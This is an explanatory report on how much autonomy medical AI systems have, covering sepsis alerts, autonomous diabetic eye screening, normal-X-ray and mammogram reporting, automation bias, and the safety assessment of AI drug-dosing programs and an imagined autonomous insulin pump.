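Some of the encouraging results come from weaker designs. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) reports that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after a hospital introduced an alert for emergency nurses, but other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Many studies don't measure patients' outcomes. Only three of the 11 in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) did. Wong and colleagues did not measure the effect of Epic's second version on deaths either, though 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. No randomised trial appears to have compared TREWS with either version.

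### What level 1 tells the staff

Some hospitals have changed who must respond to an alert without letting software treat patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an Epic score that detects deterioration in general, not just sepsis. When the score was high enough, the software automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. The team went out more often and fewer patients died, though the study shows only an association.

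This system would still be at level 1 on Festor and colleagues' scale, because people decide on the treatment. It would probably fall under autonomous decisions in Lyell and colleagues' classification, since nobody approves the call. Neither ranking predicts whether the team will arrive in time or how often it will find a patient who didn't need it.

Level 1 means that the software will not order antibiotics, so the patient gets no treatment until a person acts. In the TREWS hospitals, staff had still not assessed more than a quarter of alerts after three hours. A hospital that installs such a system has to decide which nurse, doctor or pharmacist must answer an alert at night, and who takes over if that person is busy.

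## Reading medical images without a clinician

A few products that read medical images go further than sepsis alerts and issue a result without a clinician looking at the image. IDx-DR does this for every eligible patient, but it looks for only one disease. ChestLink reports the ordinary chest X-rays it rates as clearly normal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

### One disease, every eligible patient

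Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, brings the test to primary care clinics, which these patients visit anyway. It works in four steps:

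1. A member of staff photographs each eye twice with a specific camera, centring one picture on the optic nerve and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. Software checks the four pictures within seconds for focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If they are not good enough, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more.
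3. Separate detectors search the pictures for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another program combines their outputs.
4. The software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. Patients with a positive result go to an eye speciali­st, and the others return later for another test.

The result arrives while the patient is still in the clinic and goes straight into the health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023).

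The FDA authorised the system only for people aged 22 or older. The main trial excluded people already diagnosed with the eye disease, people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had had laser treatment or injections in the eye. A patient who comes in with blurred vision is therefore outside the group the trial tested and needs an eye specialist, whatever the software's result.

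### The 2018 trial

The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care clinics. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training. Certified photographers then took a cross-sectional scan and a second set of pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and showed depth. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but a separate company kept the software locked and held the results until the end.

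| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

The software's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flagged, was 87.2% after statistical modelling. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it cleared, was 90.7%. Both exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, though the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

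Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. Most of these misses were not urgent. The software flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed they needed immediate evaluation, but it missed 3 of the 19 cases of swelling at the centre of the retina that showed up on the cross-sectional scan.

The software could grade the images of 819 of 852 people, or 96.1%. Operators took all four pictures correctly on the first try for about 65% of people, and 24% needed eye drops. Cataracts were often the cause of imaging problems. Of the 33 people whose images the software could not grade, 10 had the disease. If a clinic sends all 33 to an eye specialist, it misses none of those 10. If it sends them home, the share of diseased patients it finds falls to 173 out of 208, or 83%.

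An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the better photographs that the experts used, to beginners operating the camera, and to a less selected group of patients. A hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss about 3 in every 100 cases instead of 13.

A negative result also covers fewer diseases than an eye examination would. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only 5 of them. It flagged 13 of the 26 people with deposits or tissue loss that can indicate macular degeneration. The software was not designed to find these diseases, but a patient who hears that her eye test was fine may not know that.

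Specialists also miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Without the AI, many patients would probably not be examined.

### IDx-DR in practice

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). The best evidence of benefit is for screening rates. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites the ACCESS randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, in which 100% of young people assigned to an autonomous test during a diabetes appointment completed screening, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Although everyone in the autonomous test group was screened, nine of the 25 with an abnormal result did not go on to see a specialist. The participants were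 8 to 21 years old, below the age for which the FDA had authorised the system.

Evidence on accuracy in routine use is more scattered. The same review reports that EyeArt, a rival system, detected 95.7% of the disease that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. Much of the newer work comes from manufacturers. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes three trials of another rival, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. It was written by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of whom work for the system's maker or for a regulatory consultancy.

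The maker of IDx-DR has also developed LumineticsGo, which uses a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The earlier trial could not show whether the software would work with these poorer pictures, so the company ran a new study at eight clinics in 2023.

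### Chest X-rays that look normal

ChestLink is made by Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, and has a CE mark, which allows its sale in Europe. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons why ChestLink reports only normal X-rays. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and the software has only the image, while radiologists also know the patient's history. If ChestLink detects any possible sign of an abnormality, it leaves the X-ray to a radiologist.

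Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. The hospital first runs it on old X-rays to estimate how many it could report. In the second stage, ChestLink writes preliminary reports that staff check, which gives the hospital evidence from its own patients and scanners. In the third, it issues final reports by itself.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) tested ChestLink on old X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool on X-rays from four Danish hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies that tool as ChestLink. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger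 test that a British team presented at a radiology conference.

| Study | X-rays | Rated normal by ChestLink | Any abnormality or disagreement | Serious or significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | 9,579 | 1,701 | 156 (9.2%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| Plesner and colleagues | 1,529 | 130 | 10 (7.7%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| British team, in AuntMinnie | 82,761 | 9,821 | 426 (about 4%) | 15 (about 0.15%) |

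The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In Oulu, the original radiologist had reported findings on 156 of the X-rays that ChestLink rated normal. Two radiologists who co-wrote the study reviewed these and dismissed 147 of the findings as insignificant, including healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lining of the lungs. The other nine were four slightly enlarged hearts, four slightly cloudy areas of lung and one small collection of fluid.

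Most of those judgements are probably reasonable, but the study also dismissed findings visible only in side views, because ChestLink could not yet analyse those views. A patient with such a finding would still have received a normal report. The study had no CT scans or follow-up to settle doubtful cases, and one of its authors worked for Oxipit.

The amount of work ChestLink saves also depends on the patients. About half of the Finnish X-rays were normal, compared with 28% of the Danish ones, so ChestLink had a much smaller share to report in Denmark. It cleared 18% of all X-rays in Oulu and 8.5% in the Danish hospitals, so a Danish hospital relying only on the Finnish study could expect about twice the savings it would get.

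ChestLink nonetheless caught more of the abnormal X-rays than the Danish radiologists did. It held back 99.1% of them for a human to read, while the radiologists' reports mentioned an abnormality in 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because ChestLink also held back 72% of the normal X-rays, and a radiologist who marked nearly every X-ray as suspicious would also miss very few abnormalities.

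### Rates that mislead

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays. The software cleared between 15% and 99.8% of X-rays, depending on the study. The highest figure comes from an Indian study of about a million X-rays, in which the software missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones. Because abnormal X-rays were so rare, only 0.1% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal. By that measure, the software looks safer than ChestLink in Oulu, even though it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

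Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. This seems too confident, since only two of the 11 studies they reviewed followed patients as they came in, and the larger of the two was their own. Software that writes complete reports on any chest X-ray is less ready. In February 2026, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described a comparison of four generative models. The share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the rate of invented findings ranged from 5% to 55%.

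Radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). An image that is normal for an old patient with chronic lung disease or for someone who has just had surgery might be worrying in a healthy 25-year-old. Even a correct report of "normal" can mislead, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. A radiologist who has read the referral can recommend one.

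Auditing also becomes harder, because once radiologists stop reading these X-rays, the hospital can no longer find the software's errors by comparing its reports with the radiologists'. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample. At the Finnish rate, they would find about one significant error in every 190 X-rays, so a hospital that checked 50 a month could easily go several months without finding any.

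In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms in organised breast screening. Vara says around 97% of mammograms are normal. Its monitoring system tracks changes in equipment at each site, along with the number of women called back for more tests and the number of cancers found. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram.

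This resembles the fallback engineers expect of a self-driving car when it leaves its operational design domain. But a car can detect heavy rain within seconds, while a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more. A site that screens 1,000 women a month might find six or seven cancers, and that number will often vary by two or three through chance alone. A fault that hid one cancer a month would be hard to spot from the totals, so the site has to rely mainly on checks of its equipment and daily performance.

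### Sending each case to the right reader

Vara's software and ChestLink mainly use the image to decide whether to report a case. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue that the decision should also depend on the patient. They propose three routes: the AI reports the case alone, a clinician reads it without any AI result, or a clinician reads it with the AI's result and the reasons for it.

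They build on two earlier designs. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and otherwise leaves the case to the clinician. Jia and colleagues object that some decisions, such as a diagnosis of cancer, need a human even when the AI is confident.

Leibig and colleagues (2022) let software report mammograms it classified as normal with high confidence and gave the rest to radiologists without showing them its results. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had classified as suspicious with high confidence, a warning appeared. In a test on old mammograms, this raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 compared with radiologists alone. Changing a threshold usually improves one of these but worsens the other, so a gain in both suggests that the software and the radiologists made different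 mistakes. Jia and colleagues consider this design the closest to their own, but think it relies too much on the software's confidence.

They list six criteria for choosing a route and apply them to COBIx, a program that examines biopsies from the large bowel.

| Criterion | What the designers must ask | COBIx |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Can they define the input, the output and the patients exactly? | Stained slides of large-bowel tissue from adults |
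| Clinical context | Does the patient's history or another test make the AI less reliable? | A past transplant or an abnormal endoscopy sends the case to a pathologist |
| Criticality of the decision | How much does each output affect the patient? | Even a small area of possible cancer sends the slide to a pathologist |
| AI confidence | Does the score predict how often the AI is right? | Only confidently normal slides can go out without a pathologist |
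| Failure modes of the AI | Which cases does it tend to get wrong? | Suspected spirochetosis, a bacterial infection that barely changes the tissue, could go to a pathologist if COBIx proved poor at finding it |
| Failure modes of humans | Where do clinicians tend to err, and could the AI help? | Not used, because pathologists' errors vary too much |

COBIx would first reject slides that are blurred, have folded tissue, or contain tissue from outside the large bowel. It would then classify the rest as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, depending on whether the tissue shows abnormal growth and whether the case is urgent. If it classifies a slide as normal with high confidence and the endoscopist saw nothing wrong, the report could go out without a pathologist's review. If the endoscopist did see something, a pathologist must look at the slide. Slides classified as abnormal with high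 confidence go to a pathologist along with the program's result. Uncertain slides also go to a pathologist, who sees the result only on request.

The endoscopy rule is the cleverest part because it uses information that the slide does not contain. But microscopic colitis, a common cause of chronic diarrhoea, usually looks normal through the endoscope and shows only under the microscope, so doctors often take biopsies from a healthy-looking bowel to check for it. For patients with this disease, a normal endoscopy is no reason to trust a normal result from the program.

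The confidence score is another weak point, which is a good reason to have the other five criteria. A score of 0.9 should mean that the program is right nine times out of ten, but Jia and colleagues note that neural networks, the kind of program used here, tend to be overconfident, and that researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure confidence.

The scheme is still a proposal, and several of its authors have ties to Histofy, a pathology software company. They write that regulators had approved no device for autonomous use, which overlooks IDx-DR and ChestLink.

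### The same autonomy with twice the error rate

The share of released reports that are wrong depends on how many biopsies are normal to begin with. Let *p* be the share of biopsies that are normal, *r* the share of normal biopsies that the software releases, and *m* the share of abnormal biopsies that it releases by mistake. The share of released reports that are wrong is then

m(1 − p) / [m(1 − p) + rp].

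Jia and colleagues report that 30% to 40% of large-bowel biopsies are normal. Suppose a laboratory gets 1,000 biopsies, 350 of them normal, and the software releases 60% of the normal ones and 0.3% of the abnormal ones. Both release rates are invented.

| | 350 normal | 200 normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal biopsies released (60%) | 210 | 120 |
| Abnormal biopsies released (0.3%) | 1.95 | 2.4 |
| All reports released | about 212 | about 122 |
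| Share of released reports that are wrong | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The right-hand column could describe a specialist hospital that mostly sees patients with known bowel disease. Its software has the same error rates and the same authority as in the first laboratory, yet a released report is about twice as likely to be wrong. The software also saves less work, because pathologists have to read 878 biopsies, compared with 788 in the first laboratory.

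Jia and colleagues warn that the released cases are likely to be the ones clinicians deal with fastest, so even the larger saving, 21% of the biopsies, would reduce the work by less than 21%.

### How much a human check adds

Many hospitals would prefer to have a clinician confirm every result, but the safety of this depends on whether the clinician notices when the software is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong.

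| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A product on the market should make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, so it would do less damage overall. But automation bias tends to be stronger with more accurate software, so the product's rare errors may be harder to catch.

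The effect also occurs with human advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), which Jia and colleagues cite, doctors read chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Humans had written all of it. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whatever its label, although radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI as poorer. Warning doctors to distrust the computer may therefore do little, because they can rate advice poorly and still follow it.

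Jia and colleagues also cite a large 2015 American mammography study by Lehman and colleagues. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with software that marked suspicious areas and 87.3% without it. That software was much weaker than today's and produced many false marks. The study is still a useful warning, because American clinics had by then used such software for years, assuming that a second opinion could only help.

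Human review takes time even when it catches errors. If Danish radiologists had reread the 130 X-rays that the software cleared, and had caught abnormalities at their usual rate of 72%, they would have found about seven of the software's ten misses. They might well have found fewer, since the missed abnormalities were presumably subtle. In Oulu, Alanampa, Keski-Filppula and Tervonen (2026) instead used software to check nearly 10,000 X-rays for lung nodules that radiologists had missed. It flagged 410 X-rays and helped to find nine significant abnormalities, so people had to review about 46 flagged X-rays for each abnormality found.

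### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians may also get worse at the task itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel during the examination. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

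The doctors were experienced, and a drop of six percentage points within months is large. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a doctor who takes over when the software fails may find fewer growths than she did before she started using it.

If AI handles the normal X-rays alone, radiologists would see mostly abnormal ones and could lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees would have fewer easy cases to learn from. Jia and colleagues think this could lead to overdiagnosis. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into radiologists' work, which would also supply the random sample for the audit but would use up some of the time saved.

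### Trials in which readers and software did well

The best evidence for combining the two comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

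Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the share of women called back rose only slightly, from 1.9% to 2.1%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the number that come to light between screening rounds is also important. Screening had missed many of these cancers. Gommers and colleagues (2026) later reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that reducing the radiologists' workload led to many more missed cancers.

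The German PRAIM study supports the same conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the study covered 463,094 women, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with Vara's software and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed.

Advice that is usually right can improve radiologists' average performance and still mislead them when it is wrong, so these results are consistent with the false-suggestion experiment. Besides showing radiologists advice, MASAI used the software's score to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read. This resembles the routing that Jia and colleagues propose, except that a person still read every mammogram. The same was true in PRAIM, so neither study tested reporting a mammogram as normal without a radiologist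 seeing it, which Vara's new certificate permits.

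## Dosing drugs in intensive care

A program that doses drugs has to decide repeatedly, and each dose changes the patient's condition before the next decision, whereas software that reads an X-ray does not change the image. Two British research projects have examined the safety of dosing programs in detail. One tested the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. The other studied an autonomous insulin pump that so far exists only as a scenario.

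### How the AI Clinician learned

About four in ten patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mm Hg, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. They give fluid until it stops helping and then start a vasopressor. Doctors now dispute both that target and the balance between fluid and vasopressors.

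The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis, treated in Boston intensive care units between 2001 and 2012. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. Reinforcement learning then needs four things:

- State: the patient's condition in a block, which the program assigns to one of 750 groups of similar patients.
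- Action: one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose.
- Reward: points for an outcome, positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not.
- Policy: the rule that gives the recommended action for each state.

One way to find a policy is Q-learning, which the developers used for a later version. It estimates a value Q for giving dose *a* in state *s*:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

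Here *r* is any immediate reward, *s′* is the patient's next state, and "max" selects the best dose available in that state. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A death lowers the value of the last doses before it, then of the doses that led to those, and so on back through the stay. The policy recommends the dose with the highest value.

### Harder to test than a classifier

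Most medical AI uses supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs of skin tumours labelled with the diagnosis. Researchers can test it on new photographs and count the errors. Festor and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for the AI Clinician.

Doctors have no agreed correct dose to compare the AI's advice with. A large volume of fluid may improve the heart's output now but damage the kidneys later, and doctors weigh these effects differently.

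The AI Clinician also can't learn by trial and error, as software can with a video game. Trying out vasopressor doses on patients could hurt them, and no simulator imitates a patient well enough to be used instead. The program therefore has little information about doses that doctors rarely gave.

A medical record is also incomplete, whereas a game provides all the information a player needs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of a program that advises more fluid because some fluid losses don't appear in the record, while the clinician can see that the patient already has too much fluid.

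Finally, the effects of a dose are delayed and hard to separate from other causes. Blood pressure may respond immediately, the kidneys may respond after hours or days, and survival becomes clear only weeks later. Doctors also give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so high doses are associated with death in the records even where they helped.

This may explain why the AI Clinician seemed to have learned not to treat very ill patients, a criticism cited in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020). The same problem weakens the developers' early evidence that fewer patients died when doctors' doses matched the program's advice, because those patients may have been easier to treat.

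### Four dangerous decisions

Doctors can agree that some doses are dangerous even when they don't agree on the best one. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four dangerous dosing decisions with the help of clinical experts, then counted how often doctors had made them at 984,269 points in the Boston records.

| Decision counted as dangerous | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians did it |
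|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| The highest vasopressor dose, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the large veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| The highest fluid dose, with normal blood pressure, high pressure in the large veins and more than 10 litres of fluid already retained | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

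The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer dangerous choices than the doctors in three of the four situations, but the difference was not significant in the one in the table's third row. The researchers then trained a new version with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous choice, which they set by trial and error.

| | Dangerous decisions | Per 1,000 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 21.8 |
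| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 20.4 |
| Version with penalties | 18,929 | 19.2 |

The new version made 12% fewer dangerous choices than the doctors, or between two and three fewer per 1,000. (The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions fit two descriptions, which could account for the gap, but so could a slip in the addition.)

About 70% of the doctors' decisions classed as dangerous were in the first row, where that label is most doubtful. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, so many may have tolerated it deliberately. Some patients near the end of life also remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Doctors may also allow high blood pressure deliberately, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. If many of these decisions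 were sound, a program that makes fewer of them is not necessarily safer.

The penalty also discourages dangerous advice but doesn't forbid it, and the new version still gave such advice nearly 19,000 times. This may be partly because every patient in a state gets the same recommendation, even if one has a blood pressure of 54 and another of 60. A separate rule blocking these doses would be stricter, but it would also block them for the patients who need them.

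The researchers estimated from the old records how much reward each policy would earn. The original program scored 99.5, the new version 90 and the doctors 0. They expected the new version to score lower than the original because its reward included the penalties. The programs' large lead over doctors is hard to trust, since the researchers estimated their scores from patients the programs had not treated. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not compare patients' outcomes after safe and dangerous decisions.

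### Doctors in a simulated ward

Later studies tested doctors together with the program. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put doctors in a simulated intensive care ward with a patient mannequin, a data chart, an experimenter playing the nurse, and AI recommendations on a screen. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a simulation with 40 doctors of varying seniority, designed to find out what makes them trust or question the advice.

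In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately unsafe. Other doctors had tested the cases beforehand, with 93% agreement with the researchers' ratings of which advice was safe.

Simulations of this kind test whether doctors reject bad advice, which is the main safety question for a program that only advises. They can't show whether good advice helps patients, and two reviews from 2026 suggest that evidence of this is still missing. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment comes from old records, and concludes that advisory use is appropriate but unsupervised use is premature. *Hyper-inflammation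 and immunosuppression* likewise recommends testing programs such as the AI Clinician on new patients before hospitals use them.

### An insulin pump in Derby

The second project took place in an intensive care unit in Derby, England. Patients there often receive 6 to 12 infusions at once, and errors are common with intravenous drugs. The researchers imagined a 68-year-old man or woman with type 2 diabetes, pneumonia and sepsis, who needs insulin through a drip. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe three versions of the patient's care, which correspond roughly to levels 1, 2 and 5 on a scale the team modelled on the driving levels:

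- Manual (level 1): the nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, programs the pump, and adjusts the insulin according to a protocol.
- Automated (level 2): the pump checks the patient, nurse, drug and prescription by barcode, then programs itself. It involves the nurse only if something in the records suggests that the standard protocol may not work.
- Autonomous (level 5): the pump also selects the protocol, measures blood sugar continuously, and adapts the insulin to the patient within preset limits.

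"Level 5" overstates this pump's autonomy because, unlike a level 5 car, it works only within fixed limits and alerts a human when it can't handle a situation. It would be at level 3 on Festor and colleagues' dosing scale.

In 2019, the researchers interviewed 13 hospital staff, five technology developers, four regulators or standards specialists, and four former intensive care patients about the pump. Most were positive about AI in general, but all four patients valued the company of nurses, and one would have felt lost with machines alone, however well they worked.

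One nurse doubted that the pump would save much time. She adjusts infusions while assessing the patient, so automation would free up "only seconds", and she also uses the adjustment to look at the patient and talk to the family. This is a serious objection to relying on her as the backup, because the pump would take over a routine task that keeps her informed, yet she would still need to understand the situation when it failed.

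A staff member who trains others listed what else affects blood sugar. Steroids and adrenaline can disturb it, nurses start and stop feeding, and some drugs come dissolved in a sugar solution. A pump that receives only sugar readings can respond to a rise but can't determine whether the infection or a drug's sugar solution caused it.

Nurses also worried about blame. One imagined explaining a death to a coroner and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" She thought the patient would still be her responsibility. The sample was small, came from one country, and was reacting to a description, so the interviews are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they would be.

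*Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026) reports more recent interviews with critical care nurses, which found similar support for technology under human direction. One nurse wanted a robot to ask before acting. That would suit a robot that helps to turn a patient, but a pump that changed the insulin dose every 15 minutes would need approval 48 times in a 12-hour shift.

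### Three ways to look for hazards

The Derby team analysed the work around the pump with three methods, each suited to a different kind of problem.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) maps the activities that make up a job and examines how ordinary variation in one affects the others. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) identified 38 activities in giving an infusion. They found that nurses sometimes start a drug before the doctor has written the prescription, because the patient needs it urgently or the doctor is busy. A second nurse is supposed to check each infusion, but the check may be brief, come after the infusion has started, or not happen.

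These habits break the rules, but some help the unit cope when it is busy. A pump that refused to start without an electronic prescription could delay urgent treatment. Sujan and colleagues suggest letting the nurse override the pump, which would then remind the doctor to complete the prescription. The Derby clinicians who described the habits were members of the research team. The analysis doesn't measure how often each habit occurs.

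Human reliability analysis divides a task into steps and identifies how a person could fail at each one. Sujan and colleagues applied one version, SHERPA, to the current process, then mapped how the autonomous pump would change it. The analysis and interviews drew attention to automation bias and to the nurse's new role as a supervisor. For example, a pump may manage several septic patients well and then fail to detect that the next one needs tighter control of blood sugar, and a nurse who has come to trust it may not notice. Sujan and colleagues propose that the pump explain its decisions and mark uncertain ones, such as a change of dosing scale that it rates as only 70% likely to be right. A hospital might also need nurses who specialise in supervising AI.

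A bow-tie analysis puts a hazard in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The team used SMART for its analysis, a tool from NHS Digital, which was then the health service's technology body. University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* gives a typical finding, in which the pump wrongly registers that it is authorised to go outside clinical guidelines. According to the guidance, bow-tie analysis is less likely to identify the trade-offs found by functional resonance analysis or the psychological details found by SHERPA.

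The bow-tie example concerns the pump's authority, which an autonomy level describes at least roughly. Late prescriptions, skipped checks and misplaced trust depend on how the intensive care unit works, so a hospital that examined only the pump's authority would probably overlook them.

### A handover at two in the morning

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 14 mmol/l at 2 a.m. and rising by 4 an hour, even though the pump is already giving the maximum insulin allowed. The hospital wants new treatment to take effect before the level reaches 20, which at this rate will happen at 3:30. These numbers are invented, but the problem comes from the interviews. The staff trainer asked when a pump that keeps raising the dose would recognise that "there's something really not happening right here".

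The pump has to call early enough for someone to respond. If a nurse needs 10 minutes to notice the alert and reach the bed, 10 to work out what is wrong, and the new treatment takes 30 to work, the total is 50 minutes. The pump must therefore call when blood sugar reaches

20 − 4 × 50/60 ≈ 16.7 mmol/l,

which is at 2:40. If it also has to allow 15 minutes for a first call that nobody answers, the threshold falls to about 15.7 and the call must go out at 2:25. An earlier call gives people more time, but more of the calls will be unnecessary because some rises would have levelled off. Staff in intensive care can already hear more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, according to research that Sujan and colleagues cite.

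The pump, or the system that sends its alerts, needs an up-to-date list of who is covering whom, because the patient's own nurse, the obvious person to call, may be unavailable. The Derby unit generally has one nurse per patient, far better staffing than on an ordinary ward. But Furniss and colleagues report that nurses take breaks, fetch equipment and get drawn into emergencies, while a colleague at the next bed may cover for them. That colleague may not know the patient. If the patient needs more insulin than the prescription allows, the nurse will also need a doctor, who may be dealing with an emergency on another ward.

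The nurse who responds to the alert must quickly find out why the insulin isn't working. The line may be disconnected, the sensor may be faulty, or the patient may have started a steroid. Sujan and colleagues suggest showing the reason for the alert, the history of doses and readings, and a forecast. If the message said only "control lost", the nurse would have to reconstruct the last few hours herself. She would also need to see the patient's other drugs and feeding, and check the line by hand.

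The alert also has to reach her. Sujan and colleagues envisage an audible alarm and an alert in the electronic record. But *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals had connected their pumps to electronic records. In the other hospitals, someone out of earshot might never learn of the problem.

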